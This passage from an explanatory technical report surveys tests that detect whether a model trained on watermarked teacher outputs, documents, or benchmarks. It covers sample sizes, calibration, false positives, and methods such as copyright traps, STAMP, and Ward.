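The researchers next varied the student's training. To make differences easy to see, they marked all the training data and scored only 10,000 predictions, in reading mode and without a record. The standard student had 7 billion parameters and a learning rate of 10⁻⁵. The learning rate sets how far each training step moves the parameters.

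| Training | Average log₁₀ p |
|---|---|
| Standard | −32.4 |
| Learning rate five times as high | −49.6 |
| Learning rate ten times as high | −58.0 |
| One pass through the data | −20.8 |
| Two passes | −29.2 |
| Four passes | −34.8 |
| Q-LoRA | −11.0 |
| Student with 13 billion parameters | −33.2 |

The trace is clearer when the student fits the marked data more closely. Q-LoRA, a popular lightweight method that trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the original model unchanged, weakened the evidence most. A distiller could choose gentler training to make detection harder, but the student would probably also learn less from the answers. The sizes of the student and teacher hardly mattered. Students of two larger Llama 2 models gave values of −31.1 and −31.7.

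**Window length** mattered far more. To compare lengths, the researchers had the teacher continue Wikipedia articles and trained students only on the watermarked continuations. They scored 30,000 tokens of each student's text with closed-model access. The first column of results shows ordinary detection in 100 tokens of the teacher's text.

| Watermark | Window | Log₁₀ p for the teacher's text | Log₁₀ p for the student |
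|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 1 | −8.6 | −43.7 |
| Green list | 2 | −6.4 | −10.2 |
| Green list | 4 | −6.7 | −1.4 |
| Gumbel-max | 1 | −7.7 | −47.2 |
| Gumbel-max | 2 | −7.6 | −18.4 |
| Gumbel-max | 4 | −7.1 | −2.8 |

All six watermarks were about equally easy to detect in the teacher's text, but with a window of four the student carried barely any trace, even though all of its training data was marked. A provider that chooses a watermark only for detecting machine-written text could easily pick a window too long for detecting distillation. Although Gumbel-max is distortion-free for single tokens, it left at least as strong a trace as the green list.

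The **rest of the training data** also affects the result. When 10% of the data was watermarked, the average log₁₀ p was −15 if the other 90% came from the same teacher without a watermark, and −32 if it consisted of human-written instructions. The researchers suspect that human writing shares fewer word sequences with the teacher's answers. The teacher's unmarked answers contain many of the same windows with ordinary continuations, which would dilute the preferences the student learns from marked text.

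Alice may not know what subjects or languages Bob collected. To measure the effect, the researchers prompted a student trained on marked English text with Wikipedia articles in five languages. Log₁₀ p was below −50 for English, but it was −7.8 for French, −5.7 for Spanish, −4.0 for German and −2.1 for Catalan. Alice can miss most of the evidence if she guesses wrong, so she can test several kinds of text and combine the p-values with Fisher's method, which Sablayrolles and colleagues had used to combine results across image classes. The combined log₁₀ p for the five languages was again below −50.

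A watermark can also carry a number, such as a customer's identifier. Sander and colleagues tested a method by Yoo and colleagues in which each token encodes two bits of the number. The key and the window determine which two bits, and divide the vocabulary into four groups, one for each value those bits can take. The server favours tokens from the group that matches the bits' actual value. A tester recovers the number by checking which groups the student uses most often. With closed-model access and a record, the researchers tried numbers of 8, 16 and 32 bits. They recovered more of the bits correctly as the marked share rose, but longer numbers were harder to recover. Sixteen bits could distinguish 65,536 customers, but a student trained on answers from many accounts would probably inherit a mixture of their numbers.

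The test works best with watermarks that hash a window of preceding tokens. Sander and colleagues did not try it on the fixed-sequence scheme of Kuditipudi and colleagues, which estimates its p-values by simulation. They calculated that reaching a p-value of 10⁻¹⁰ with that scheme would take about 10¹⁶ times as many operations as with the hashed schemes.

Bob can also try to remove the trace. The researchers retrained the student with a marked share of 10% on human-written conversations, using the same settings. The average log₁₀ p rose from −15 to −8. This made the p-value about ten million times as high, but it was still low enough to be strong evidence. They did not test more determined attempts, such as rephrasing the answers before training. *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* concedes that a skilled attacker may be able to remove the traces.

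### Detection without a watermark

Membership inference needs no watermark. It uses the fact that a model usually predicts text it has trained on better than new text. Sander and colleagues built a version for comparison, which requires open-model access and a record of Bob's queries:

1. Alice cuts her recorded outputs into pieces of 256 tokens and measures how well Bob's model predicts each one.
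2. She adjusts each result for the complexity of the text, which she estimates with the compression program zlib.
3. She does the same with new outputs from her model that Bob cannot have used.
4. She compares the two sets of results with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. For every possible value, it calculates the share of results below that value in each set, and it takes the largest difference between the two shares.

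This difference can be large if Bob used everything in the record. Outputs he didn't use behave like new text, so the difference shrinks in proportion to the degree of supervision. A gap of 40 percentage points becomes 4 points if Bob used only a tenth of the record.

With an exact record, membership inference gave p-values as low as 10⁻³⁰, so a provider that has such a record has little need for a watermark. Its p-values stayed below 10⁻⁵ when Bob had used more than about 2% of the record. Below 2% it became unreliable, and without a record its results were random. The watermark test's p-values stayed below 10⁻⁵ in the same range, with only 5% of the student's training data marked.

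The comparison also made membership inference fairly easy, because the recorded and new outputs came from the same teacher and the same kind of prompt. In a real dispute, a provider would have to show that the two sets of outputs differed only in whether Bob could have trained on them. If the new outputs covered harder subjects, for example, an innocent model might predict them less well than the recorded ones, which could produce a false positive. Sander, Fernandez and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Benchmark Contamination Through Watermarking*, cite work by Duan and colleagues that found membership inference ineffective for language models in realistic conditions. They also note that such methods lack guarantees about their false positive rates, which makes it easier for an accused company to deny the charge.

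## 2024 to 2026: How much evidence the test needs and when it accuses the innocent

A provider can make the radioactivity test more sensitive by scoring more tokens, and the number it needs depends mainly on the strength of the trace. Suppose the green list holds 25% of the vocabulary and the student picks green tokens 25.2% of the time. In 10,000 scored tokens, that is 20 extra green tokens against a standard deviation of about 43, which gives a z-score of about 0.5. In a million tokens, it is 2,000 extra green tokens against a standard deviation of 433, which gives a z-score of about 4.6 and a p-value of about 2 in a million.

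### Sample size for a weak trace

The surplus grows in proportion to the number of scored tokens N, but the standard deviation grows only with √N. Solving for N gives

N = [(z₁√(γ(1 − γ)) + z₂√(g(1 − g))) / (g − γ)]²

Here γ is the green list's share of the vocabulary, g is the student's green share, z₁ is the z-score that the threshold requires, and z₂ depends on the desired power. A threshold of 10⁻⁵ requires z₁ = 4.26. For 50% power, z₂ is 0, because the student's average score then lies on the threshold. For 90% power, z₂ is 1.28.

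| Student's green share | Tokens for 50% power | Tokens for 90% power |
|---|---|---|
| 25.1% | 3.4 million | 5.8 million |
| 25.2% | 850,000 | 1.44 million |
| 25.5% | 136,000 | 231,000 |
| 26.0% | 34,000 | 58,000 |

Halving the surplus of green tokens quadruples the number of tokens the test needs. A stricter threshold increases the requirement much less. At a green share of 25.2% and 90% power, lowering the threshold from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻¹⁰ raises it from 1.44 million tokens to 2.7 million.

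Scored tokens are those that remain after filtering and de-duplication. In the closed-model experiment of 2024, Sander and colleagues kept about 40% of the text they collected. At that rate, 1.44 million scored tokens require 3.6 million generated ones, or 36,000 answers of 100 tokens each.

A provider that uses many keys needs more tokens. In *Keyrings and TextOrca* (December 2026), the French AI company Mistral described a Gumbel-max watermark that picks one of several hidden sets of keys for each request. Its experiments used up to 64 sets. If a student learns equally from 64 keys, each key's surplus is about 1/64 of what a single key would leave. Adding up the scores for all the keys restores the full surplus but makes the noise √64 = 8 times as large. The provider then needs 8² = 64 times as many tokens, or about 92 million in the example above.

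The number of tokens the test needs also depends on the type of watermark. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee (2026), in *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect*, compared Gumbel-max with textGrain, a 2026 watermark that preserves more of the model's randomness. They studied edited texts in which only a share ε of the tokens still carry the mark. Let Δ be the total probability the model gives to all tokens except the most likely one. With the best possible test, the number of tokens needed grows like 1/(ε²Δ) for Gumbel-max and like 1/(ε²Δ²) for the basic version of textGrain. If the most likely token has a probability of 95%, Δ is 0.05, and textGrain needs roughly 20 times as many tokens, ignoring constant factors.

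The usual Gumbel-max detector, which adds up the scores, lacks this advantage. Its requirement grows like textGrain's, so a better test could sometimes find traces that the usual one misses. The proofs concern edited text, and nobody has yet shown that the same limits hold for student models, whose preferences are weak at many positions rather than strong at a few.

### Power with closed-model access

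Xu, Robey and colleagues (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, ran enough trials to estimate the test's power when the tester has only closed-model access. Their watermark, ADFP, adapts the green list with the help of a proxy, a small model that stands in for the unknown student. Instead of adding the same bonus to every green token, ADFP changes the logit of token t by

λ · q(t) · (G − L)

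where q(t) is the proxy's probability for the token, G is 1 for a green token and 0 for a red one, L is the total probability of all green tokens, and λ sets the strength. The formula estimates how much training on that token would raise the student's preference for green. It mostly affects tokens that the proxy already considers likely and leaves improbable ones almost alone.

The teacher, a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters, solved 7,473 school maths problems. Xu and colleagues ran 100 trials with students trained on marked solutions and 100 with students trained on unmarked ones. In the hardest setting, the tester saw only text, had no record of the training data, and was testing a student from a different model family than the proxy. At the most lenient threshold that flagged no innocent student, the test detected 55% of the students trained on ADFP solutions and 24% of those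 trained on green-list solutions.

Even this modest power required marks strong enough to lower the teacher's accuracy. The teacher solved 67% of the problems with ADFP and 66% with the green list, compared with about 80% when either mark was milder. An even stronger green list reduced the teacher's accuracy to 47%, yet the typical closed-model p-value was still between 0.18 and 0.76, depending on how the researchers trained the student. In a separate experiment that mixed marked and unmarked solutions, the evidence was weak for both methods when the marked share was small.

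The evidence is much stronger when the tester knows the training questions. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Leave No TRACE*, rewrote four datasets with SynthID-Text, trained three models on each, and asked the models the original questions. They collected 100,000 tokens of answers and scored the 40,000 with the highest entropy, as estimated by another model, because a student's inherited preferences should be clearest there. The twelve p-values ranged from 2 × 10⁻¹⁷² to 0.05. The two weakest, 0.03 and 0.05, both came from Microsoft's Phi-3-mini.

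The trace also survived further training. Zhang and colleagues took a student model with a p-value of 2.2 × 10⁻⁹⁴ and trained it on OpenOrca, a collection of 2.94 million unmarked examples. The p-value rose to 2.6 × 10⁻³⁶, which is still extremely low. But their test gave doubtful results for innocent models, so these p-values may overstate the evidence.

A provider can also put the mark in the teacher's parameters. In *WoE Wrote It?*, te Lintelo, Wu and Picek (2026) did this for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, called experts. They trained a few secret experts to favour one fixed green list. To check a text, the owner runs it through the marked model, finds the positions where those experts were active, and counts the green tokens that follow. After distillation into an ordinary model, the test recognized 79% to 81% of the student's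 texts at a nominal false positive rate of 1%. The researchers were studying stolen models, so they assumed that the distiller had the teacher's parameters. A fixed list is easy for a student to learn, as Gu and colleagues found for green lists without a window, but it is equally easy for a forger to learn.

### Distilled reasoning traces

In the 2024 experiment, the student models mainly learned to follow instructions. In 2026, Sander and colleagues tested whether their TextSeal watermark also transfers when a student learns mathematical reasoning. The teacher was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, an open reasoning model with 14 billion parameters, and the student was Qwen2.5-3B, with 3 billion.

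They selected 5,000 problems that the student could not solve. The teacher wrote four solutions to each problem, one with each of three watermarks (Gumbel-max, TextSeal and SynthID-Text) and one without a watermark as a control. TextSeal is a variant of Gumbel-max that switches at random between two keys, here using the second key for 10% of tokens. All three watermarks used a window of three tokens. The researchers discarded unfinished, repetitive and wrong solutions, then trained a separate student on the remaining reasoning traces from each condition.

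The students were tested in reading mode, on the same traces they had trained on. After de-duplication, 1.4 to 2.2 million predictions remained for each watermark. The last three columns of the table give the students' accuracy on GSM8K's 1,319 test problems. Before training, the student solved 64.5% of them.

| Watermark | Traces kept | Log₁₀ p for the student | Accuracy, all traces | Accuracy, equal number of traces | Accuracy, equal amount of text |
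|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel-max | 1,991 | −24.8 | 78.8% | 77.7% | 78.6% |
| TextSeal | 2,352 | −35.8 | 79.9% | 81.0% | 79.7% |
| SynthID-Text | 2,408 | −13.5 | 75.2% | 78.8% | 79.6% |
| None (control) | 2,400 | not given | 75.5% | 78.8% | 77.6% |

The watermarks did not stop the students from learning, and the differences in accuracy are probably noise. The control student, for example, scored 3.3 points higher when the researchers cut its training data from 2,400 traces to 1,991.

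Gumbel-max often made the teacher repeat itself, so fewer traces passed the filter, and those that did were shorter. Its student therefore trained on less text. Two comparisons corrected for this by using equal amounts of data. In these, Gumbel-max replaced TextSeal as the mark with the strongest signal, and all three marks remained clearly detectable.

The p-value for TextSeal is uncertain because Sander and colleagues report conflicting figures for the student trained on all the TextSeal traces and do not reconcile them. The table's figure of about 10⁻³⁶ comes from the paper's appendix and gives more weight to high-entropy positions. The paper's comparison of weighting methods gives 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰ with the same weighting and 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴ without any. Any of these figures would be overwhelming evidence, but only if the test is well calibrated.

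The trace was faint. For Gumbel-max, an average score only 0.9% above the value expected from an innocent model would give a p-value of 10⁻²⁴·⁸ over 1.4 million predictions.

The tester in this experiment had the best possible conditions, with open-model access, an exact record of the training text, and a student trained only on marked traces. Sander and colleagues did not test closed-model access, a small marked share, or further training on other data. Their earlier results suggest that each of these would weaken the evidence, and a distiller could combine all three.

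### Calibration

A test is calibrated if the share of innocent models that get a p-value below any given threshold matches that threshold. Among 1,000 innocent models, about 10 should get a p-value below 0.01. If 50 do, the test makes five times as many false accusations as the provider believes.

None of the twelve innocent models that Zhang and colleagues tested had a p-value below 0.10, which the researchers took as evidence that their test was robust against false positives. But six of the p-values were 0.98 or higher, and a calibrated test would produce a value that high about once in 50 cases. A p-value near 1 does not flag a model, but it means that the score was unusually far below average. A random SynthID-Text key is equally likely to give each token a 0 or a 1, so a key with all these values reversed would be just as probable. With that reversed key, the same six innocent models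 would have had p-values of about 0.02 or lower, and the researchers' threshold of 0.05 would have flagged them all.

The likely cause is repetition, since the published algorithm does not remove duplicates. All three models tested with one dataset's key scored 0.98 or higher, which would make sense if their outputs contained the same phrases.

Checking calibration directly takes many innocent cases. Sander and colleagues ran the TextSeal detector on a million unmarked Wikipedia passages and found that its false positive rates matched the nominal ones down to about 10⁻⁴. At 10⁻⁵, a million passages should produce only ten false positives, too few for a precise check. Training a million innocent students would be impractical. In the largest check on students, by Xu and colleagues, 100 innocent trials produced no more low p-values than expected. Like the 24 trials of 2024, these are too few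 to check a threshold of 10⁻⁵.

A tester can instead compare the suspect model's score with the scores of a group of innocent models, as *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning* (2025) does. This requires no formula for how those innocent models' scores vary. But with 99 innocent models, the p-value cannot fall below 1 in 100.

Xu and colleagues chose a cautious formula, p = exp(−2n(g − γ)²), where n is the number of scored positions. It holds for any independent scores between 0 and 1, so they could also apply it to a student's next-token probabilities, which do not follow a binomial distribution. However, it has less power than the binomial test. For a million tokens with a green share of 25.2%, it gives a p-value of 3 in 10,000, whereas the binomial test gives 2 in a million.

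The theoretical p-value is calculated as if the provider drew a fresh key for every test, but in practice the provider tests every model with the same key. If that key favours a few very common phrases, many innocent models will score slightly too high. De-duplication reduces this effect, and Sander and colleagues also checked their keys on unmarked text before using them. A provider has to make this check before it examines a suspect, just as it has to choose the test images in advance under DAWN.

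A negative result can also mislead. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) tried a published method for detecting a green-list watermark without the key. The method found nothing in ten configurations on Claude, which Anthropic says is watermarked, but it worked on a local model with similar amounts of text. Controlled experiments revealed one possible reason. Some watermarks skip windows they have already used, and if the server also counts windows in the prompt as used, it leaves unmarked exactly the tokens that the method examines. The audit was inconclusive, but it shows why a method that works on a stand-in model may miss a watermark in the real one.

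### Testing many suspects

A provider that tests 200 models, each with five keys and four kinds of prompt, runs 4,000 tests. If all the models are innocent and the threshold is 0.001, about four tests will be positive. At a threshold of 10⁻⁵, the expected number of false positives is 0.04, so the chance of at least one false accusation is about 4%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable total risk of a false positive by the number of tests. To keep the total risk at 1% across 4,000 tests, the provider needs a threshold of 0.01/4,000 = 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ for each test. With a green share of 25.2% and 90% power, this raises the required sample only from 1.44 million tokens to 1.6 million. TextSeal's text detector applies the same correction on a smaller scale. It searches a document in three ways, takes the lowest p-value and multiplies it by three.

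The provider also has to account for tests it doesn't report. If it checks the p-value after every 100,000 tokens and stops once the value is low enough, each check is another chance for a false positive. The provider can avoid this by fixing the sample size in advance.

Low thresholds matter even more when few suspects are guilty. Suppose 10 of 1,000 suspect models trained on marked answers, and the test has 50% power. At a threshold of 0.01, it flags about five guilty models and ten innocent ones, so about two in three accusations are false. If the threshold were 10⁻⁵ and the power stayed the same, the test would still flag about five guilty models, with about a 1% chance of flagging any innocent one.

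### Whether the student trained on marked text

The null hypothesis of Xu and colleagues is that the student's output is independent of the key. A low p-value is grounds for rejecting it and concluding that the key influenced the output somehow, which is slightly weaker than showing that the student trained on marked text. The test doesn't address whether such text came through the provider's API or whether its use was forbidden, though a provider may take a low p-value as proof of all three.

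With closed-model access, the test can flag a chatbot that was never trained on the teacher's outputs. The chatbot might secretly forward difficult questions to the teacher and return its answers. It might search the web and quote a page that contains marked text, or its operator might have put marked text into hidden instructions. De-duplication removes windows that appear in the tester's own prompt, but the tester cannot see the rest of the chatbot's input. With open-model access, the tester controls the whole input and can rule out these explanations.

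### How marked text reaches a student by accident

Even if the student did train on marked text, its developer may have collected that text from the web instead of querying the teacher. Anthropic marks Claude's answers with a version of SynthID-Text, and Google uses SynthID-Text for Gemini. People paste these answers into websites, and companies collect web pages to train new models, so the training data can contain plenty of text from both. Each provider has its own key, so text from Gemini does not trigger a test for Claude's mark.

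None of the experiments above trained a student on ordinary web text with a small amount of marked text mixed in, but a rough estimate is possible. In Sander and colleagues' 2024 experiment, the result for a marked share of 5% corresponds to a surplus of about 0.4 percentage points. If the surplus shrinks in proportion to the marked share, a web collection with 0.1% marked text would leave a surplus of 0.008 points. A million scored tokens would then give a z-score of only 0.2, and reaching a p-value of 10⁻⁵ would take about 530 million tokens.

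The trace in a real case could be stronger. If 0.1% of a 10-trillion-token collection is marked, it contains 10 billion marked tokens, about 14,000 times as many as in the 5% experiment. Far more windows would then appear often enough for a student to learn them.

Concentrated contamination is a more immediate concern, because people publish large collections of model answers for others to train on. OpenOrca, which Zhang and colleagues used as unmarked training data, consists of answers from OpenAI's GPT models. If a future collection contains marked answers, they could make up 5% or more of the instruction data of any company that downloads it. The test cannot distinguish such a company from one that bought the same answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

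More data does not solve this problem, because a larger sample also makes smaller accidental traces significant. Comparing the size of the suspect's surplus with that of similar models trained at about the same time helps. Suppose ten models from companies that the provider doesn't suspect have surpluses of around 0.03 points, all below 0.06. A suspect with a surplus of 0.2 points would stand out, but one with 0.05 points would not, even though 25 million scored tokens would give it a p-value of about 4 in a billion.

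### From exposure to forbidden use

Account records can help show that the text came through the API. If a student model shows a strong trace on the answers that one group of accounts received, but a much weaker one on new answers about the same subjects, it probably trained on those particular answers. This does not show who collected them, since the account holder might have published the answers and another company might have downloaded them. To connect the accounts to the student's owner, the provider needs other evidence, such as IP addresses.

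Whether the use was forbidden depends on contracts and law, and lowering the p-value from 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³⁰ does not help settle it. A server that watermarks every answer also watermarks those sent to customers who have permission to train on them. A company that downloaded a public dataset may never have accepted the provider's terms. Sander and colleagues also note that it is unsettled whether a model trained on another model's outputs counts as a derivative work.

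## 2024 and 2025: Marks that show which documents or benchmarks a model was trained on

Since 2024, researchers have adapted inherited marks so that those who own texts but no AI model, such as newspapers, novelists and benchmark makers, can test whether a company trained a model on their work. In their 2026 paper on TextSeal, Sander and colleagues list retrieval systems, benchmark contamination and copyright as areas where researchers already use radioactivity.

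The owner marks the texts before publishing them, so they always have a full record of what to look for. The marks are hard to detect because one owner's texts are a tiny part of the billions or trillions of tokens used in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. By comparison, copied answers can make up several per cent of the data used to fine-tune a student.

### Random strings and lookalike letters

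*Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (Wei, Wang and Jia, 2024) proposed two marks for collections of documents. The first is a string of random characters at the end of every document, which a website can hide from human readers. The second replaces some letters with Unicode characters that look the same, such as a Cyrillic "а" for a Latin "a". A secret random seed determines which letters to replace in each word. A tokenizer splits the altered words into unusual fragments.

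The test for a random string works as follows:

1. The owner draws one string at random, adds it to all the documents and publishes them.
2. When a suspect model appears, the owner measures its loss on the string. The loss is the average of −log p over the string's tokens, so it is low if the model predicts the string well.
3. The owner draws another 999 strings in the same way, without publishing them, and measures the loss on each.
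4. The owner ranks all 1,000 strings from lowest to highest loss. The p-value is the published string's rank divided by 1,000.

If the model was not trained on the published string, nothing distinguishes that string from the other 999, so it has a one in 1,000 chance of ranking first. This holds even if the model predicts certain characters more easily, because that bias affects all the strings.

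### Why ordinary membership inference lacks this guarantee

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* that ordinary membership inference is statistically unsound as proof. To know its false positive rate, an accuser would need to see how the suspect model behaves when trained without the disputed text. Outsiders can't make this comparison because they don't know the rest of the training data, and retraining a large model is too expensive.

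Accusers therefore compare the disputed text with unseen text, which may differ in other ways. *STAMP Your Content* measured such differences with a classifier that only counts words. The classifier's AUC is the probability that it ranks a random text from one group above a random text from the other, where 0.5 is chance. The AUC was above 0.8 in four of five collections when the classifier compared original texts with machine-written rephrasings, but only 0.51 to 0.57 when both versions were rephrasings watermarked with different keys.

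A random draw removes the problem because the owner knows exactly how the unpublished alternatives arose. As in DAWN, a timestamped hash of the secret seed could show that the owner made the draw before seeing the model.

### How many copies a model has to see

Wei and colleagues trained small models on parts of the Pile, a large public text collection. Marking more documents lowered the models' loss on the string, but going beyond 200 documents made little further difference. Longer strings also made the mark easier to detect, because the average loss over more tokens varies less by chance. When several owners used lookalike letters independently, their marks weakened one another, because the model's training data already contained most of the possible spellings. Random strings did not have this problem.

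To study a much larger model, Wei and colleagues used marks that were already in its training data. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, trained partly on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites where programmers often post cryptographic hashes. These hashes look like random strings, so the researchers compared BLOOM's loss on them with its loss on newly drawn random strings. They estimate that detection is reliable once a hash occurs at least 90 times, using a lenient threshold that allows a false positive rate of up to 5%. BLOOM's loss on some 128-character hashes was more than ten standard deviations from the average after only 12 occurrences, while other hashes were harder to detect because most of their copies were in a single document.

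Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024), in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models*, found a much higher requirement. The name comes from the fictitious streets that mapmakers once added to their maps to expose copying. The researchers inserted machine-written sequences into public-domain books, which became part of the training data for CroissantLLM, a model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 3 trillion tokens. They then checked how well the model's loss separated these traps from similar sequences it had never seen:

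| Length of trap | Copies in the book | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| 25 tokens | 1,000 | 0.56 |
| 50 tokens | 1,000 | 0.63 |
| 100 tokens | 10 | 0.55 |
| 100 tokens | 100 | 0.64 |
| 100 tokens | 1,000 | 0.75 |

Even the best result is too weak to support an accusation based on one trap, though a publisher with many marked documents could pool the evidence. The trap that produced it also adds 100,000 tokens to a book, which more than doubles the length of the average book in the collection (98,000 tokens). That much text could be hidden in a news site's pages but not in a novel.

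The difference from BLOOM is plausible because BLOOM has about 135 times as many parameters and trained on roughly an eighth as much text, which could let it memorize more of that text. Its hashes were also less predictable than the traps. Meeus and colleagues found that the least predictable traps were the easiest to detect, with an AUC of about 0.8, compared with 0.65 for the most predictable ones.

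### Benchmarks rewritten with a watermark

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions. If the questions end up in a model's training data, which researchers call contamination, the model's score partly measures memory. The benchmark's maker can mark the questions before release, but the mark must not change how hard they are. Replacing letters with lookalikes makes the questions harder. In the tests in *STAMP Your Content*, it cut Llama 3 8B's score on the TriviaQA benchmark from 68.9% to 44.3%.

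In their 2025 benchmark study, Sander and colleagues marked the wording of the questions instead. They had a Llama 3 model rephrase each question using a green-list watermark with a two-token window and half of the vocabulary on the green list. One physics question became "What factor, aside from an object's mass, determines its acceleration?", in which 73% of the tokens are green. Models scored about the same on the original and rephrased versions of most benchmarks, although the smaller rephrasing model spoiled some maths questions.

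The researchers then trained models with 1 billion parameters from scratch on 10 billion tokens of web text. In 4, 8 or 16 of the 10,000 training steps, they replaced the web text with questions and answers from three marked benchmarks. They tested each model by running it in reading mode on the marked questions. In the table, "gain" is the increase in the model's score, in percentage points, measured with the questions in a different format from the one used in training.

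| Contaminated steps | ARC-Easy: log₁₀ p | Gain | ARC-Challenge: log₁₀ p | Gain | MMLU (5,000 questions): log₁₀ p | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | – | −0.3 | – | −0.9 | – |
| 4 | −3.0 | 4.3 | −1.2 | 3.1 | −5.7 | 5.1 |
| 8 | −5.5 | 9.5 | −4.5 | 9.9 | below −12 | 10.2 |
| 16 | below −12 | 18.2 | below −12 | 24.9 | below −12 | 23.5 |

A gain of about 10 points always came with strong evidence of training on the benchmark. Smaller gains can go undetected on a small benchmark. On ARC-Challenge, which has only 64,000 tokens, a gain of 3.1 points gave a p-value of about 0.06. A gain of 5.1 points was easy to detect on MMLU because it has 325,000 tokens.

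The p-value tracks the gain in benchmark score more closely than the number of contaminated steps. A 135-million-parameter model needed 16 contaminated steps to gain about 6 points on MMLU, while the 1-billion-parameter model needed four for a similar gain. Both had p-values around 10⁻⁵. This suits benchmark makers, who care more about whether a score is inflated than about how often the questions appeared in training.

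Longer windows made detection stronger, the opposite of their effect in the distillation experiments. On ARC-Easy with 16 contaminated steps, log₁₀ p was −6 without a window, −26 with a one-token window and −39 with a two-token window. The share of green predictions was 53% in all three cases. The difference came from de-duplication, which left 5,000 predictions to score without a window and 47,000 with a two-token window, because a short text contains few distinct short windows.

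### One published version and several private ones

*STAMP Your Content* uses watermarked rephrasings in a different way. The owner has a language model rewrite each document several times, each time with a different watermark key, then publishes one version chosen at random and keeps the others private. A model that trained on the published versions should find them less surprising than the private ones. The test measures surprise by perplexity, which is the exponential of the loss. For document i, the difference is

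dᵢ = perplexity of the published version − average perplexity of the private versions

A paired t-test then checks whether the differences are negative on average, using t = d̄ / (s/√n), where d̄ is their mean, s their standard deviation and n the number of documents. Suppose the published versions of 1,000 questions have a perplexity 0.1 lower on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of 1. Then t is −3.2 and the p-value is about 0.0008. Comparing versions of the same document removes most of the noise, since a difficult question is difficult in every version.

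The watermark only makes the versions differ at random and adds slightly surprising word choices, which models memorize more easily. The test does not count green tokens. Watermarking lowered the p-values by a factor of 18 to 210 compared with unmarked rephrasings.

The researchers continued training Pythia 1B, an open model, on 6.7 billion tokens that contained 1,000 questions from each of four benchmarks. Each question appeared only once, and each benchmark made up less than 0.001% of the text. The p-values ranged from 7 × 10⁻⁴ to 7 × 10⁻⁶. In a similar experiment, the p-value was about 3 × 10⁻¹² for 500 research-paper abstracts and 0.002 for 44 posts from a newsletter. The evidence would probably be weaker if the texts appeared early in a much longer training run.

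The test could mislead if a model happens to prefer the published key's word choices without having trained on the texts. The few checks for this are reassuring. When the researchers used the same keys to mark texts that the model had not seen, the p-values lay between 0.07 and 0.73. Tests of six collections on five models that had not trained on them gave no p-value below 0.12.

*STAMP Your Content* also compared its method with the radioactivity test on two benchmarks that appeared four times in 2 billion tokens. The radioactivity test detected neither benchmark, with p-values of 0.61 and 0.13, while STAMP's p-values were close to zero. The comparison used a weaker watermark and fewer questions than Sander and colleagues' main experiment, in which four contaminated steps were enough for clear detection on MMLU. STAMP still appears more sensitive when a text is short and rare.

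Its drawback is that authors have to publish a machine-rephrased version of their work. When 40 researchers reviewed rephrasings of their own abstracts, 28 found them acceptable or better than the original, 11 wanted minor edits and one wanted major edits. Many novelists would probably be less willing to accept rephrasings of their work.

### Documents in a retrieval system

A company can also use documents without training on them. In retrieval-augmented generation, the system searches a store of documents for those most relevant to a user's question and gives them to the model with the question. This does not change the model's parameters, so a test for memorized text does not detect this use.

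*Ward* (Jovanović, Staab and colleagues, 2024) showed that a watermark can pass from a retrieval system's stored documents into its answers. The documents' owner publishes rephrased versions with a green-list watermark and asks the suspect system one open-ended question about each. If the system retrieves a marked document, its answer tends to reuse some of the wording. The owner pools the answers, removes repeats and counts the green tokens. With γ = 0.25 and 100 answers of 400 tokens each, a green share of 25.9% is enough for a z-score of 4. The owner has to base the questions on the unmarked originals, because questions with marked wording greatly increased false positives.

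For realism, the test used articles that different language models had written about the same invented events. A system could therefore have all the facts in the owner's article without having the article itself. This caused errors in three competing methods, which relied on facts or similarity of meaning, but Ward was correct in every run. Ward also worked when the system's instructions forbade verbatim quotation and, with one model, when software blocked every ten-token overlap with the stored text. A test took at most about 100 questions and cost less than $2 at late 2024 prices.

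The weakest p-value for a system that held the documents was about 10⁻⁹. In the 60 runs with systems that did not, at least four p-values were below 0.012, though fewer than one would be expected by chance. None came near the threshold of 3 × 10⁻⁵, but the excess is a reason to keep the threshold strict. A positive result could also mean that the model was trained on the documents, since training would leave a trace in its answers too.

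### Access and data cleaning

The methods differ in the access they need and in how often the marked text must appear:

| Method | Access to the suspect | Appearances in the experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Random strings | Token probabilities | About 90 in BLOOM |
| Copyright traps | Token probabilities | 1,000 in one book |
| Watermarked benchmark | Most probable next token at each position | 4 to 16 training steps |
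| STAMP | Token probabilities | One |
| Ward | Text answers | One copy in the document store |

Most commercial chatbots do not offer the access that the first four methods need. Sander and colleagues suggest that the developer of a closed model could run the benchmark test itself without releasing the parameters, but outsiders would then have to trust the reported p-value.

Developers also often remove duplicates from their training data. Removing duplicate documents leaves traps in place, but some developers also delete any passage of 50 or more tokens that occurs elsewhere in the data, which would remove most copies of a long trap. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, therefore made every copy slightly different. They fine-tuned CroissantLLM on books with ten copies of a 100-token trap. Changing four tokens in each copy lowered the AUC only from 0.90 to 0.87, whereas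 a single copy gave 0.59. If the changes are spread evenly, the copies rarely share a passage long enough for the filter to catch.

Other marks resemble ordinary writing, which makes them harder to filter out. *LexiMark* (2025) replaces the least predictable words in a sentence with even less predictable synonyms. *Robust Data Watermarking in Language Models by Injecting Fictitious Knowledge* (2025) adds invented facts to documents. The owner can later check whether a chatbot was trained on the documents by asking it about those facts, without needing token probabilities. However, the owner has to publish false statements.

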